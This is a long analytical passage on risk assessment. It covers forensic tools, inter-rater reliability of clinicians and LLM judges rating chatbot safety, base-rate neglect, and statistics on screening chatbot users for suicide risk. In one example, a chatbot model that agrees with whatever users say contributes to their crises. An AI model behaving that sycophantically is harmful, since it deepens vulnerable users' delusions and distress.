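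Chevalier complains that studies often leave out the summary rating, and the large comparison by Viljoen and colleagues did so too. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, a study of three tools for young offenders, accepts that structured professional judgment guides match actuarial tools when researchers use them mechanically, but finds too few comparisons with final judgments to be confident about those. *Predicting Reoffending Using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)* followed young male offenders in Hunan, China, for five years but could not test the guide's summary ratings because the psychiatrists there had not typically recorded any.

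The better evidence on judgment comes from Guy and from Fazel and colleagues. Guy found that SPJ performed best when researchers used the summary ratings. Fazel and colleagues asked for the number of people that each study of an SPJ guide had classed as low, moderate or high risk. If those classes were the assessors' own ratings, as the method intends, judgment performed about as well as fitted formulas. Chevalier's near-identical AUCs for totals and ratings support the same conclusion.

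This need not conflict with the poor record of overrides, because a probation officer who overrides the LS/CMI discards the result of a validated scoring rule, and the HCR-20 gives assessors no such result.

### Studies by a tool's own designers

People who design a tool tend to report better results with it than other researchers do. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008) found this for three actuarial instruments, the VRAG, the SORAG and the Static-99. Scores correlated 0.37 with reoffending when one of the tool's designers had worked on the study and 0.28 when none had, which is equivalent to explaining about 14% and 8% of the variance. The VRAG's designers replied with a reanalysis that included unpublished studies and found similar AUCs in the two groups of studies, but they didn't report a statistical test.

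Palo Alto University describes a later meta-analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), which covered nine tools of both kinds. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a moderate or high rating among people who reoffended with the odds among people who did not. The ratio was 6.2 in studies by a tool's designers and 3.1 in independent studies. If a tool gave a moderate or high rating to half of the people who did not reoffend, it would give one to 86% of those who did at a ratio of 6.2, and to 76% at a ratio of 3.1. None of the 25 studies that involved a tool's designer or translator disclosed that involvement as a conflict of interest.

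Supporters of both methods should therefore discount their best figures. The odds ratio for actuarial tools was 5.4 in studies by the tools' designers and 2.6 in independent studies. For SPJ guides, it was 8.6 and 5.1. The designers had contributed only six samples for each type of tool, too few to establish this difference for either type separately. The difference also disappeared when the researchers counted moderate-risk people as low-risk.

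In the independent studies, SPJ guides did better than actuarial tools (5.1 against 2.6). But we can't conclude much from this about how SPJ guides compare with the VRAG, because nearly half of the independent actuarial samples used either the PCL-R, which is a test of psychopathic personality, or the LSI-R, which predicts crime in general.

It is hard to know how much of the authorship effect is bias. Designers may get higher accuracy because they train their assessors more thoroughly, in which case others could match it by copying the training. They may also test people who resemble the original sample, or leave disappointing results unpublished. If unpublished results explain the gap, the higher accuracy was never real.

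More recently, Burghart, Ryland and others reviewed 29 studies of tools that police officers use, covering 256,125 people. *Risk assessment at the policing stage*, by Burghart, summarises the review. The pooled AUC was 0.67, and studies led by the tools' developers again reported notably better results than independent ones.

Often, only the people who built a system for classifying chatbot harm have tested it. For example, the agreement figures for MIT's tracker and SIM-VAIL come from the projects that developed those systems. A company that validates its own checklist should expect a flattering result, and would learn more from a test by outside researchers.

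### Whether the results apply to chatbot users

All of these studies followed offenders or psychiatric patients. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) lists ten questions to ask about a tool, covering how researchers developed it and how it performed on new people. By this standard, even a well-validated forensic tool would be a doubtful choice for chatbot incidents, because it was developed for other people and other harms.

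Forensic researchers start with a defined outcome. In 47 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, it was a new offence, which usually meant a conviction or charge in an official database. These records miss a lot of violence, but they cover even people who lose touch with the researchers. Harm to a chatbot user could be an overdose, a lost job or a delusion that grows firmer, and no single database records all of these. A tool that predicts one may not predict another. The company would have to choose a narrower outcome, such as a psychiatric admission within six months.

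It would then have to find out who was admitted. Fazel and colleagues report an average follow-up of just over four years. A chatbot company usually sees only the conversations, and a user who stops writing may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died. If the company counts silence as a good outcome, a tool that correctly predicted which users would die would appear to have raised false alarms.

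A reviewer also has to predict over a much shorter period. The nearest forensic equivalent is violence inside prisons and hospitals, where studies tend to be shorter. For this violence, Campbell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 for the HCR-20 and 0.15 for the VRAG, the reverse of their order for reoffending after release. This might suggest that current symptoms and circumstances matter more in the short term, but the VRAG's figure comes from two samples, and the interval printed for the HCR-20 (0.10 to 0.24) doesn't contain the estimate. Across all the instruments in the review, those made up mainly of unchanging facts predicted violence inside institutions better, which suggests the opposite.

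The type of information differs as well. In the same review, assessments from files correlated 0.26 with violent reoffending, assessments from interviews alone 0.11, and assessments from both 0.30. Incident reviewers also work from files, but the result for files may not apply to them. A forensic file normally contains a criminal record and other people's observations, while a transcript contains mostly what the user chose to say. In that respect, a transcript is more like an interview in which nobody asked the assessor's questions.

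Numeric scoring also needs stable risk factors. Age, sex and previous violence are among the strongest predictors of violence, and their link to it changes little from year to year. In a chatbot case, one of the main risk factors is the chatbot's own behaviour, which can change with every new model. Suppose a company finds that users who write more than 200 messages in a night often end up in crisis, because its current model agrees with whatever they say. If the next model challenges suspicious beliefs and suggests a break, the same number of messages could indicate a very different level of risk, and the weight the checklist gives it would be out of date.

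The population has to be reasonably stable too, as the VRAG's poor calibration in Zurich showed. French found that tools predicted reoffending less accurately for Black and Hispanic samples than for white ones. In the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 88% of the people were men and all came from high-income countries. Chatbot users are far more varied, and many have no criminal or psychiatric record for a forensic tool to score. A new feature or a launch in another country can also change who uses the product.

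Of the two main findings, the advantage of structured methods over unaided opinion is more likely to apply to chatbots, since there is no obvious reason why experts would judge transcripts more consistently than prison files. The finding that SPJ and actuarial tools predict equally well is less useful here because it comes from tested forensic tools. A chatbot company would be choosing between a checklist and a guide, neither of which anyone has tested against outcomes, so it shouldn't claim an AUC of 0.7 for either.

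Researchers could test both methods directly by linking flagged users' conversations to their health records, as Morrin and colleagues propose for consenting patients. They would also need a sample of unflagged users to measure the harm the flags miss. Reviewers would record both the checklist total and their own summary rating before anyone knew the outcome, and outside researchers would compare how well each predicted it.

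The study would need a large sample. If 1% of flagged users were admitted to hospital within six months, the researchers would have to follow 10,000 of them to observe 100 admissions. They would also have to record which model each user had talked to, and analyse the results for each model separately if the company released a new one during the study.

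## Whether reviewers agree with one another

Such a study would take years, but a company can find out much sooner whether its reviewers agree by giving two of them the same files. If they often disagree, a user's classification depends partly on who reviewed the case.

Published agreement figures may overstate how well reviewers agree in practice. In a research study, the raters have usually trained together, they read identical files, and they know that somebody will compare their answers. Evaluators doing their ordinary work may have trained years apart and may work for opposing sides. Agreement between them, called field reliability, can be much lower than research reliability for any kind of tool. It could probably fall further with structured professional judgment (SPJ) than with actuarial scoring, because an SPJ assessor must also judge how relevant each factor is and how serious the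 overall risk is.

Field reliability is hard to measure from court cases, even though experts for both sides often score the same offender. Lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their case, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out. If the prosecution's expert gives a higher score, she may be biased, or the prosecution may have picked her because she always scores high.

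### Scores that favour the side that pays

In 2013, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment to separate these explanations, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. No lawyer had chosen them, so the choice of expert can't explain the difference.

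The experts scored each offender on two instruments. The PCL-R, the test of psychopathic personality, requires judgments such as whether a man is "glib" or "superficially charming". The Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. Scores differed more on the PCL-R, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a summary posted by RSOL Wisconsin, a group that campaigns against sex-offender laws. On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

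A small shift in score can matter a great deal near a cut-off. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* notes that a PCL-R score of 30 or more is the usual danger zone, so a six-point gap could put the same man at 27 for one side and 33 for the other.

Factual items don't remove the problem completely, because someone still has to interpret the total. Chevalier, Boccaccini and others surveyed 109 experts who evaluate people for commitment as sexually violent predators. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, experts for the two sides appeared to report and interpret Static-99R scores differently. An expert can change what a score means, without changing the score itself, by choosing which group of past offenders to compare the man being evaluated with.

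Telling evaluators to be objective probably won't help much. According to Pacific Standard, when Murrie and Boccaccini later asked participants who was most vulnerable to this bias, those in the public sector named private practitioners, and older and younger experts blamed each other.

The experiment didn't include an SPJ guide. Since the drift was larger where experts had more to interpret, an SPJ summary rating might well drift as much as a PCL-R score. Incident reviewers at a chatbot company also know who employs them, so their severity ratings could drift in the same way.

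### Three studies of clinicians rating chatbots

Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about whether clinicians can agree on the safety of a chatbot's replies.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts and addiction, and collected four language models' replies to each. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on examples. They then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity and likelihood of potential harm.

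Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICCs ranged from 0.087, for whether the reply made the chatbot's limits clear, to 0.295, for active listening. The ICC was 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood.

Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability, but it can take many raters. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For severity, the average of three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of only 0.41, and a company would need 14 psychiatrists to reach 0.75.

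Some of this poor agreement may come from the replies rather than the psychiatrists. On the severity scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, and the three psychiatrists' averages were 4.3, 3.9 and 4.7. If nearly every reply is fairly safe, the replies differ little in severity, which lowers the ICC. For example, if the variance between replies is 0.1 and the variance between ratings of the same reply is 0.4, the ICC is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, even though most ratings of a reply are within a point of each other. A set with more dangerous replies might have produced a higher ICC.

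The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. If so, asking about the two separately on a review form may add little. But a reply with no harmful content should get a 5 on both scales, so a set of mostly safe replies would produce a high correlation even if the psychiatrists judged severity and likelihood separately.

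The more encouraging study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), validates VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The researchers simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between a language model playing a user and one of three chatbots. Six clinicians rated the conversations, three per conversation, using a form with 30 items. Each item covered a single criterion, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts or named a crisis line.

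On each of five dimensions, these answers gave a conversation one of four ratings: "best practice", "high potential for harm", a middle rating for responses that fell short but were unlikely to do harm, or "not relevant". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of the 450 combinations of conversation and dimension.

A third study, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the gap. It tested chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers about subjects including self-harm, medication and emotional dependence. Ten clinicians checked a sample of 30 conversations against 22 criteria.

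| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues | Mock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 whole conversations | 30 whole conversations |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists | Six clinicians from one company, three per conversation | Ten clinicians from varied settings, three per conversation |
| Form | Eight scales from 1 to 5 | 30 items, each tied to a single criterion | 22 criteria, each met, partly met, missed or not applicable |
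| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

### What might explain the gap

Concrete items probably help reviewers agree. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, and explained afterwards that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases.

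These two would probably have agreed on whether a reply contained the words "I'm an AI", but they disagreed about how much leaving them out mattered. The VERA-MH rubric settles that in advance by classing a failure to mention AI status as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that agreement improved, both among clinicians and between clinicians and language models, once they broke the rubric into narrow questions with mostly yes-or-no answers. So part of the higher agreement comes from having the rubric's writers make the value judgments, and they may have made them badly.

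Narrow questions can also magnify small disagreements. In VERA-MH, the worst answer on a dimension determines that dimension's rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up with ratings at opposite extremes. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 63 of the 229 pairs of ratings that didn't match.

The clinicians' shared background may also have increased agreement. All six worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, and the researchers trained them and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the common employer may have inflated agreement. The clinicians in Mock and colleagues' study also had specific criteria and whole conversations, but they came from schools, hospitals, private practice and other settings, and their alpha was only 0.55. The comparison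 is suggestive rather than conclusive, because SAFE-Teen also covers many subjects besides suicide.

Whole conversations give raters more context than single replies do. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues reported having to imagine who was receiving each reply, and said a colleague might imagine someone else. The clinicians who tested SIM-VAIL agreed with one another much more on whole conversations than on single exchanges.

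Automatic "not relevant" ratings don't explain the agreement between clinicians in the VERA-MH study. If a clinician decided that a user showed no sign of suicide risk, the form marked the other four dimensions "not relevant", so two clinicians who agreed on that one point appeared to agree five times. Bentley and colleagues checked whether this inflated the result by dropping the four automatic ratings wherever at least one rater had triggered them. In a second check, they left out every combination that anyone had rated "not relevant" and counted large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81.

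Pooling the five dimensions is a more serious problem. Clinicians faulted the chatbots for failing to notice signs of risk in 1.5% of ratings, and for failing to ask about them in 53%. If every clinician had rated every conversation "best practice" for noticing risk and "high potential for harm" for asking about it, the pooled alpha would be a perfect 1, even though the ratings wouldn't show which conversations were worse. The real ratings varied more, but the pooled alpha probably still overstates how well clinicians could tell one conversation from another.

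VERA-MH's developers ran the validation, and all reported holding equity in Spring Health's parent company. Forensic tools perform much better in their designers' studies than in independent ones, so an independent test of VERA-MH might well find lower agreement.

These clinicians rated what a chatbot did in an invented conversation, whereas an incident reviewer also has to decide how badly a real user was hurt. The closest these studies come to that is an extra question at the end of the VERA-MH form about the simulated user's current suicide risk. Of the clinicians' answers, 72% matched the risk level that the researchers had written into the user's profile, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were too low. The language model may have played some users as less distressed than intended, so the clinicians weren't necessarily wrong.

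### Agreement between clinicians and language models

Bentley and colleagues also gave the VERA-MH form to an LLM judge. GPT-4o's ratings had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority view is easier to match than one person's opinion because it is steadier, so the 0.81 doesn't show that GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians better than they agreed with each other. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha for the whole group was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. The checks for "not relevant" ratings gave figures between 0.71 and 0.79.

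An overall alpha can also hide the errors that matter most. A majority of the clinicians found a high potential for harm in 106 cases, and the four judges identified between 82 and 90 of them. A company that used one of these judges to choose which conversations a person should read would have missed at least 15% of these cases.

Mock and colleagues tested newer models and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 judgments. But most of those judgments were that a criterion didn't apply to the conversation, and the alpha was only 0.63. On the 58 judgments where both the model and the majority rated the chatbot's response, the alpha was 0.66, just short of the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions.

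### Agreement about real incidents

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an incident reviewer's work. The team collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had harmed or might have harmed children. Two members independently coded a random sample of 150 before discussing any disagreements.

The coders' alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it, such as malicious use or a design that encourages overreliance. They could flag a plausible worst case when a report didn't confirm that harm had occurred, and their kappa for these flags was 0.58. Alpha and kappa aren't strictly comparable, but one might expect this order because news reports usually describe what happened to a child more clearly than why it happened or how much worse it could have been.

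Some of this agreement reflects conventions in the codebook. For example, when a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI persona, the codebook classifies the harm as physical because of its outcome. Someone without the codebook could reasonably have called it psychological. The coders had also helped develop the scheme, so outsiders would probably agree less.

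The study doesn't measure agreement on severity. The two experts who rated severity for the MIT tracker agreed poorly, but the comparison covered very few incidents. Hospitals and clinics have much more experience of grading harm, and agreement between their reviewers varies widely.

*Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, a Dutch study, reports a kappa of 0.63 for severity. *Getting the whole story*, a study of patients' complaints and staff reports, also gives 0.63 for the level of harm in complaints, though the researchers left out reports with too little information to grade. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses using a standard American harm scale reached a kappa of only 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for how long it would last. The first two studies used research reviewers, and the paper on nurses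 partly attributes its low agreement to a lack of training. The results therefore resemble the difference between reliability in research and in the field, although the cases and scales also differed.

When harm is uncommon, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on most cases. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, pairs of GPs judged whether prisoners had suffered avoidable harm. They agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, yet kappa was 0.12. If both GPs in each pair reported harm equally often, these figures imply that each reported it in about 4% of cases, and that when one did, the other agreed only about one time in six. Nearly all of their agreement was on cases where both found no avoidable harm.

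Some researchers adjust kappa for this imbalance. *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of ambulance records, reports a kappa of 0.3 and an adjusted kappa of 0.88 for the same ratings. For a yes-or-no question, the adjusted kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one, so the prison figure would rise from 0.12 to 0.86. A company could truthfully quote either number. Reporting how often a second reviewer confirmed a harm that the first had found would be more informative.

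In the prison study, the GPs and the study team agreed on only 69% of 335 cases. They often disagreed because a GP had reported harm where the team saw poor care that hadn't harmed anyone. A reviewer of chatbot incidents could similarly, and easily, give a high severity rating to an appalling conversation that left the user unhurt.

England's National Health Service now records physical and psychological harm separately. Its definition of severe psychological harm includes distress that has led, or is likely to lead, to a new mental health diagnosis, with no recovery expected within six months (Beaumont, 2026, *Harm grading in patient safety investigations*, an article sponsored by a company that carries out such investigations). A reviewer would have to predict how the man who confronted his neighbour will fare over the next six months to grade the harm he has already suffered, so two reviewers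 who agreed on every known fact might still choose different grades. The guidance lets staff revise a grade when they learn more, and a company that copied the definition should allow this too.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Suppose that 50 of 100 users will come to further harm. Two reviewers believe that longer conversations are more dangerous, so they each flag the 50 users with the longest transcripts. They agree on every file, and their kappa is 1. But if length is unrelated to further harm, only about 25 of the users they flag will come to further harm, and each reviewer will have classified about 50 of the 100 users correctly.

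Two other reviewers are each right about 80 of the 100 users and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right about 64 users and both wrong about 4, so they agree on 68 and have a kappa of 0.36. A company that chose its reviewers by how often they agree would keep the less accurate pair.

The VERA-MH clinicians may agree because they learned the same standards, and conversations with simulated users can't be used to test whether those standards protect anyone. A model's consistency across repeated runs calls for the same caution. GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.98 across five runs on the VERA-MH conversations, but on the TRAP-18 case it also answered consistently on two items where both human coders disagreed with it.

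Poor agreement between reviewers limits the accuracy of their ratings. If a company assigned each file to a randomly chosen reviewer, and reviewers' errors were unrelated to the true severity, the correlation between the ratings and the true severity could be no higher than the square root of the ICC. Jafari and colleagues found an ICC of 0.186 for severity, which would limit the correlation to 0.43 at most. So a company should require reasonable agreement before it relies on a rating, and then look for other evidence that the rating is right.

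### Whether to keep the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues object to treating disagreement as error. They interviewed the three psychiatrists and concluded that one put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether a reply would lead the user to seek help, and one emphasised cultural context. On this view, an average of their ratings represents nobody's clinical judgment, and more training would only push them to conform. The researchers recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, keeping the separate ratings, and sending the most contested cases for closer human review.

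The argument is convincing for the boundaries scale. A psychiatrist who gives 92% of replies the same mark and can explain why is applying a standard. Averaging that mark with a colleague's hides a disagreement about what chatbots should do.

The paper's account is less convincing for the other scales. The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings were finished, and by then each may have found a tidier reason for their scores than the one they had while rating. The paper also says that its strictest rater saw the most potential for harm, because that psychiatrist gave the highest scores on the two harm scales. But on the printed rubric, a high score means little or no harm. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, this one judged the replies to be safer than the others did, and the paper is wrong to describe this psychiatrist's outlook as consistently severe.

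The psychiatrists also didn't rate any reply twice, so we can't tell whether their disagreements came from principle or inconsistency. In *To trust or not to trust*, an earlier study of AI answers to questions about laryngeal cancer, reviewers did rate the same answers twice. Their agreement with their own earlier safety ratings ranged from a kappa of 0.29 to 0.53. When reviewers are that inconsistent, some of their disagreements with colleagues don't reflect settled principles.

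Reviewers may disagree because they apply different standards or because they rate inconsistently. A company could find out which by having them rate a few dozen old files again without seeing their first answers. If a reviewer gives the same unusual rating both times, her manager should ask what standard she is applying and decide whether it belongs in the rubric. If her second rating is different, the item probably needs clearer wording.

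The company still has to choose one classification when it decides whether to report an incident or contact a user. But it can store the individual ratings next to the final one, with the reason for any large gap. In the invented case, one reviewer might expect a lasting illness and grade the man's psychological harm as severe, while another expects a quick recovery and grades it lower. An average would hide that they disagree about a prediction, which the hospital may be able to settle within weeks.

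## Rare harms and neglected base rates

Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong because they all overlook how rare a harm is. People tend to ignore the base rate once they have a description of a particular person, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, demonstrated base-rate neglect with a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent and orderly, made corny puns and had little interest in other people. They asked 114 psychology students to rank nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. More than 95% thought computer science more likely than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with a third group's rankings of how closely Tom resembled the typical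 student in each field, and -0.65 with the estimated numbers of students. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though it came from a type of personality test that they expected to give the right field only 23% of the time.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates outright. They told one group that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. The average estimate that a described man was an engineer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The gap should have been much larger. By Bayes' rule:

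odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often engineers fit the description than lawyers do. Changing the group from 30% engineers and 70% lawyers to 70% engineers and 30% lawyers multiplies the odds that the person described is an engineer by 5.44, whatever the description. If the correct probability is 50% in the first group, it is about 84% in the second.

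"On the Psychology of Prediction" reports an experiment in which two groups estimated the chance that a man was an engineer. One group was told that 30% of the people in the sample were engineers, and the other was told 70%. With no description of the man, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. When they read a description that gave no hint of his job, both groups answered 50%, ignoring the base rate. Incident reviewers always have some information about a case, much of it upsetting to read, so they may make the same mistake.

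Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave clinicians a similar warning much earlier in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, arguing that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone would. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", so nobody could tell which tests met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed colleagues confusing the chance that a person with a disorder shows a certain sign with the chance that a person with the sign has the disorder. For example, even if most chatbot users in crisis write about sleeping badly, most users who write about it are not in crisis.

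### Screening a million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15% of a million users are truly at risk. An automated screen flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Staff then review the flagged users with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These four accuracy figures are invented.

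| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the screen | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Still flagged after the review | 1,080 | about 999 | 52% |

The screen wrongly flags only 1% of the users who are not at risk, but there are so many of these users that the false alarms outnumber the true cases it catches by about seven to one. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a user is at risk start at about 1 to 666. A flag from the screen multiplies them by 90 (0.90 / 0.01), and a positive review multiplies them by 8 (0.80 / 0.10), which brings them to slightly better than even.

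The review removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears 270 users who are at risk. The screen had already missed 150, so 420 of the 1,500 at-risk users (28%) go unnoticed.

The calculation assumes that staff are as accurate on flagged files as on any others, but the two stages probably don't err independently. A novelist drafting a suicide note for a character might fool both the screen and a person who sees only the transcript. If staff cleared 70% of the false alarms instead of 90%, about 2,996 would remain and the PPV would be 26%. On the other hand, staff might miss fewer than 270 real cases, because a user who states a plan outright is easy for both stages to notice.

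Meehl and Rosen's standard counts a missed suicide and an unnecessary review as equally bad, which hardly anyone would accept. By that standard, the screen alone does worse than no screen. A company that assumed nobody was at risk would misclassify 1,500 users, while the screen misclassifies 10,135. Adding the review reduces the total to 1,419, slightly fewer than with no screen.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in July 2025. With that many users, the hypothetical screen would flag nearly 8 million people a week. If each file took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 16,500 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the company's team as a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. A real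 screen for this many users has to be far more specific than 99%, or reviewers will never see most of the flags.

### What the 0.15% measures

OpenAI's figure is based on what users wrote. It may be higher than the share who are at risk, because some people write about suicide without intending it, or lower, because others never mention their intent. OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate that may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, describes such cases as rare but gives no new percentage.

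The base rate also depends on the unit being screened, and is lower for single messages than for a week of a user's conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is a third of the figure for users, even though it includes implicit indicators, because one user sends many messages.

The estimate for possible psychosis or mania is 0.07% of weekly users, which is the closest figure for the case of the man who confronted his neighbour. With the same invented accuracy, a screen for psychosis would flag 630 true cases and 9,993 false ones per million users, a PPV of 6%.

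The estimates also depend on the accuracy of the system that produced them. A screen with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none of them were at risk. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% must therefore come from a method that produces far fewer false alarms or corrects for them. The company accepts some false alarms to catch more true cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

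Even a perfect estimate of what users wrote would not show what happened to them. Steeg and colleagues found a suicide rate of 622 per 100,000 patient-years among people who had come to hospital after harming themselves. If the 1,500 users in the example died by suicide at the same rate, about nine would die within a year. A screen that found all 1,500 with no false alarms would therefore have a PPV of 100% for being at risk now and 0.6% for dying by suicide within a year. Fazel and colleagues likewise distinguish diagnostic tests, which detect a present condition, from risk tools, which predict a later event. Staff who want to offer help tonight need a diagnostic test, which is much easier to build than a risk tool.

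### Predicting violence and suicide

Forensic tools have an easier task than suicide screens because violence is fairly common in the groups they assess. In the review by Fazel and colleagues, a median of 41% of people whom violence tools rated moderate or high risk went on to be violent (a PPV of 0.41). Of those rated low risk, 91% did not (a negative predictive value of 0.91). The median base rate of violence was 32%, so predicting that nobody would be violent would have been correct for 68% of people. A low rating was therefore informative.

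If only 1% of a group were going to be violent, the same tools, with the same sensitivity (92%) and specificity (36%), would see their PPV fall to 1.4%. Their negative predictive value would rise to 99.8%, but that is little better than the 99% achieved by predicting that no one will be violent. Fazel and colleagues suggest using the tools to screen out people at low risk. That makes sense in a secure hospital, but a chatbot company already knows that nearly all of its users are at low risk and needs to find the few who are not.

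Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients. Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, published in 1954, a year before his paper with Meehl, used it to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* reports a thorough attempt to overcome those limits. The researchers rated 4,800 people admitted to a hospital for American veterans on most of the measures that earlier work had linked to suicide. Many of these measures correlated with later suicides and suicide attempts. But the researchers also tried to identify particular patients using single measures, combined scores and statistical formulas, and every method missed many cases and produced too many false alarms to be workable.

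Later work has not solved the problem. Matthew Large and colleagues (2016) pooled 37 long-term studies that sorted psychiatric patients into groups at higher and lower risk of suicide. Only about 5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide over an average of roughly five years, and about half of the suicides were in the lower-risk groups. Some statistical prediction rules may have a positive predictive value below 1%.

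Risk factors can still be useful despite these figures. *The Prediction of Suicide* (1984) attributes the false alarms to the statistics of rare events, but maintains that clinicians can recognise people at increased risk and prevent suicides through diagnosis and treatment. A patient whose risk is five times the average may well need more help, but he is still very likely to survive, so a clinician who treats "high risk" as a forecast of his death will usually be wrong.

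In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises health staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

NICE does not favour structured professional judgment (SPJ) over scoring. Its first piece of advice rules out scales as forecasts of suicide, and its second rules out SPJ summary ratings for the same purpose. But NICE does want every assessment to include a formulation and a discussion of what the person needs and how to keep them safe. In effect, it keeps the middle steps of an SPJ assessment and drops the final rating.

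A chatbot company can't follow this advice completely. NICE wrote it for clinicians who already have the patient with them and can assess everyone who has self-harmed. The company has to decide whose conversations a person should read, so it needs to rank them in some way. Screening for messages about a current plan still fits NICE's position, as long as nobody treats a flag as a prediction of death or the absence of a flag as reassurance. For suicide, the review form's field for low, moderate or high future risk is harder to defend. It would be better to record the help the user needs now, such as a crisis line or a call from someone they trust.

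### How each method handles base rates

The figures in an actuarial table depend on the base rate in the original sample. Suppose 10% of all flagged users in that sample were later admitted to hospital, and 25% of those in one score band were. The 25% figure is useful for new users only while the overall rate stays near 10%.

If a new chatbot model handles delusions better and the overall rate falls to 5%, the table will overstate the risk. Bayes' rule can correct it if the score still separates users as well as before. The overall odds have fallen from 1:9 to 1:19, so the odds for the band fall from 1:3 to about 1:6.3, a rate of roughly 14%. But the new model may also have changed what the items mean, in which case only a new follow-up study can correct the table. The error is easy to find by counting outcomes, as happened with the VRAG in Zurich.

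An SPJ rating of "high" comes with no published rate of harm, so there is no figure to go out of date or for a colleague to check. Unless the guide supplies a base rate, each assessor relies on their own estimate of how often such people come to harm. A forensic psychologist who has spent years with violent offenders might expect about one person in three to be violent. If she and a colleague with the same background moved to a chatbot company and kept that expectation, they would agree with each other while rating far too many users as high risk.

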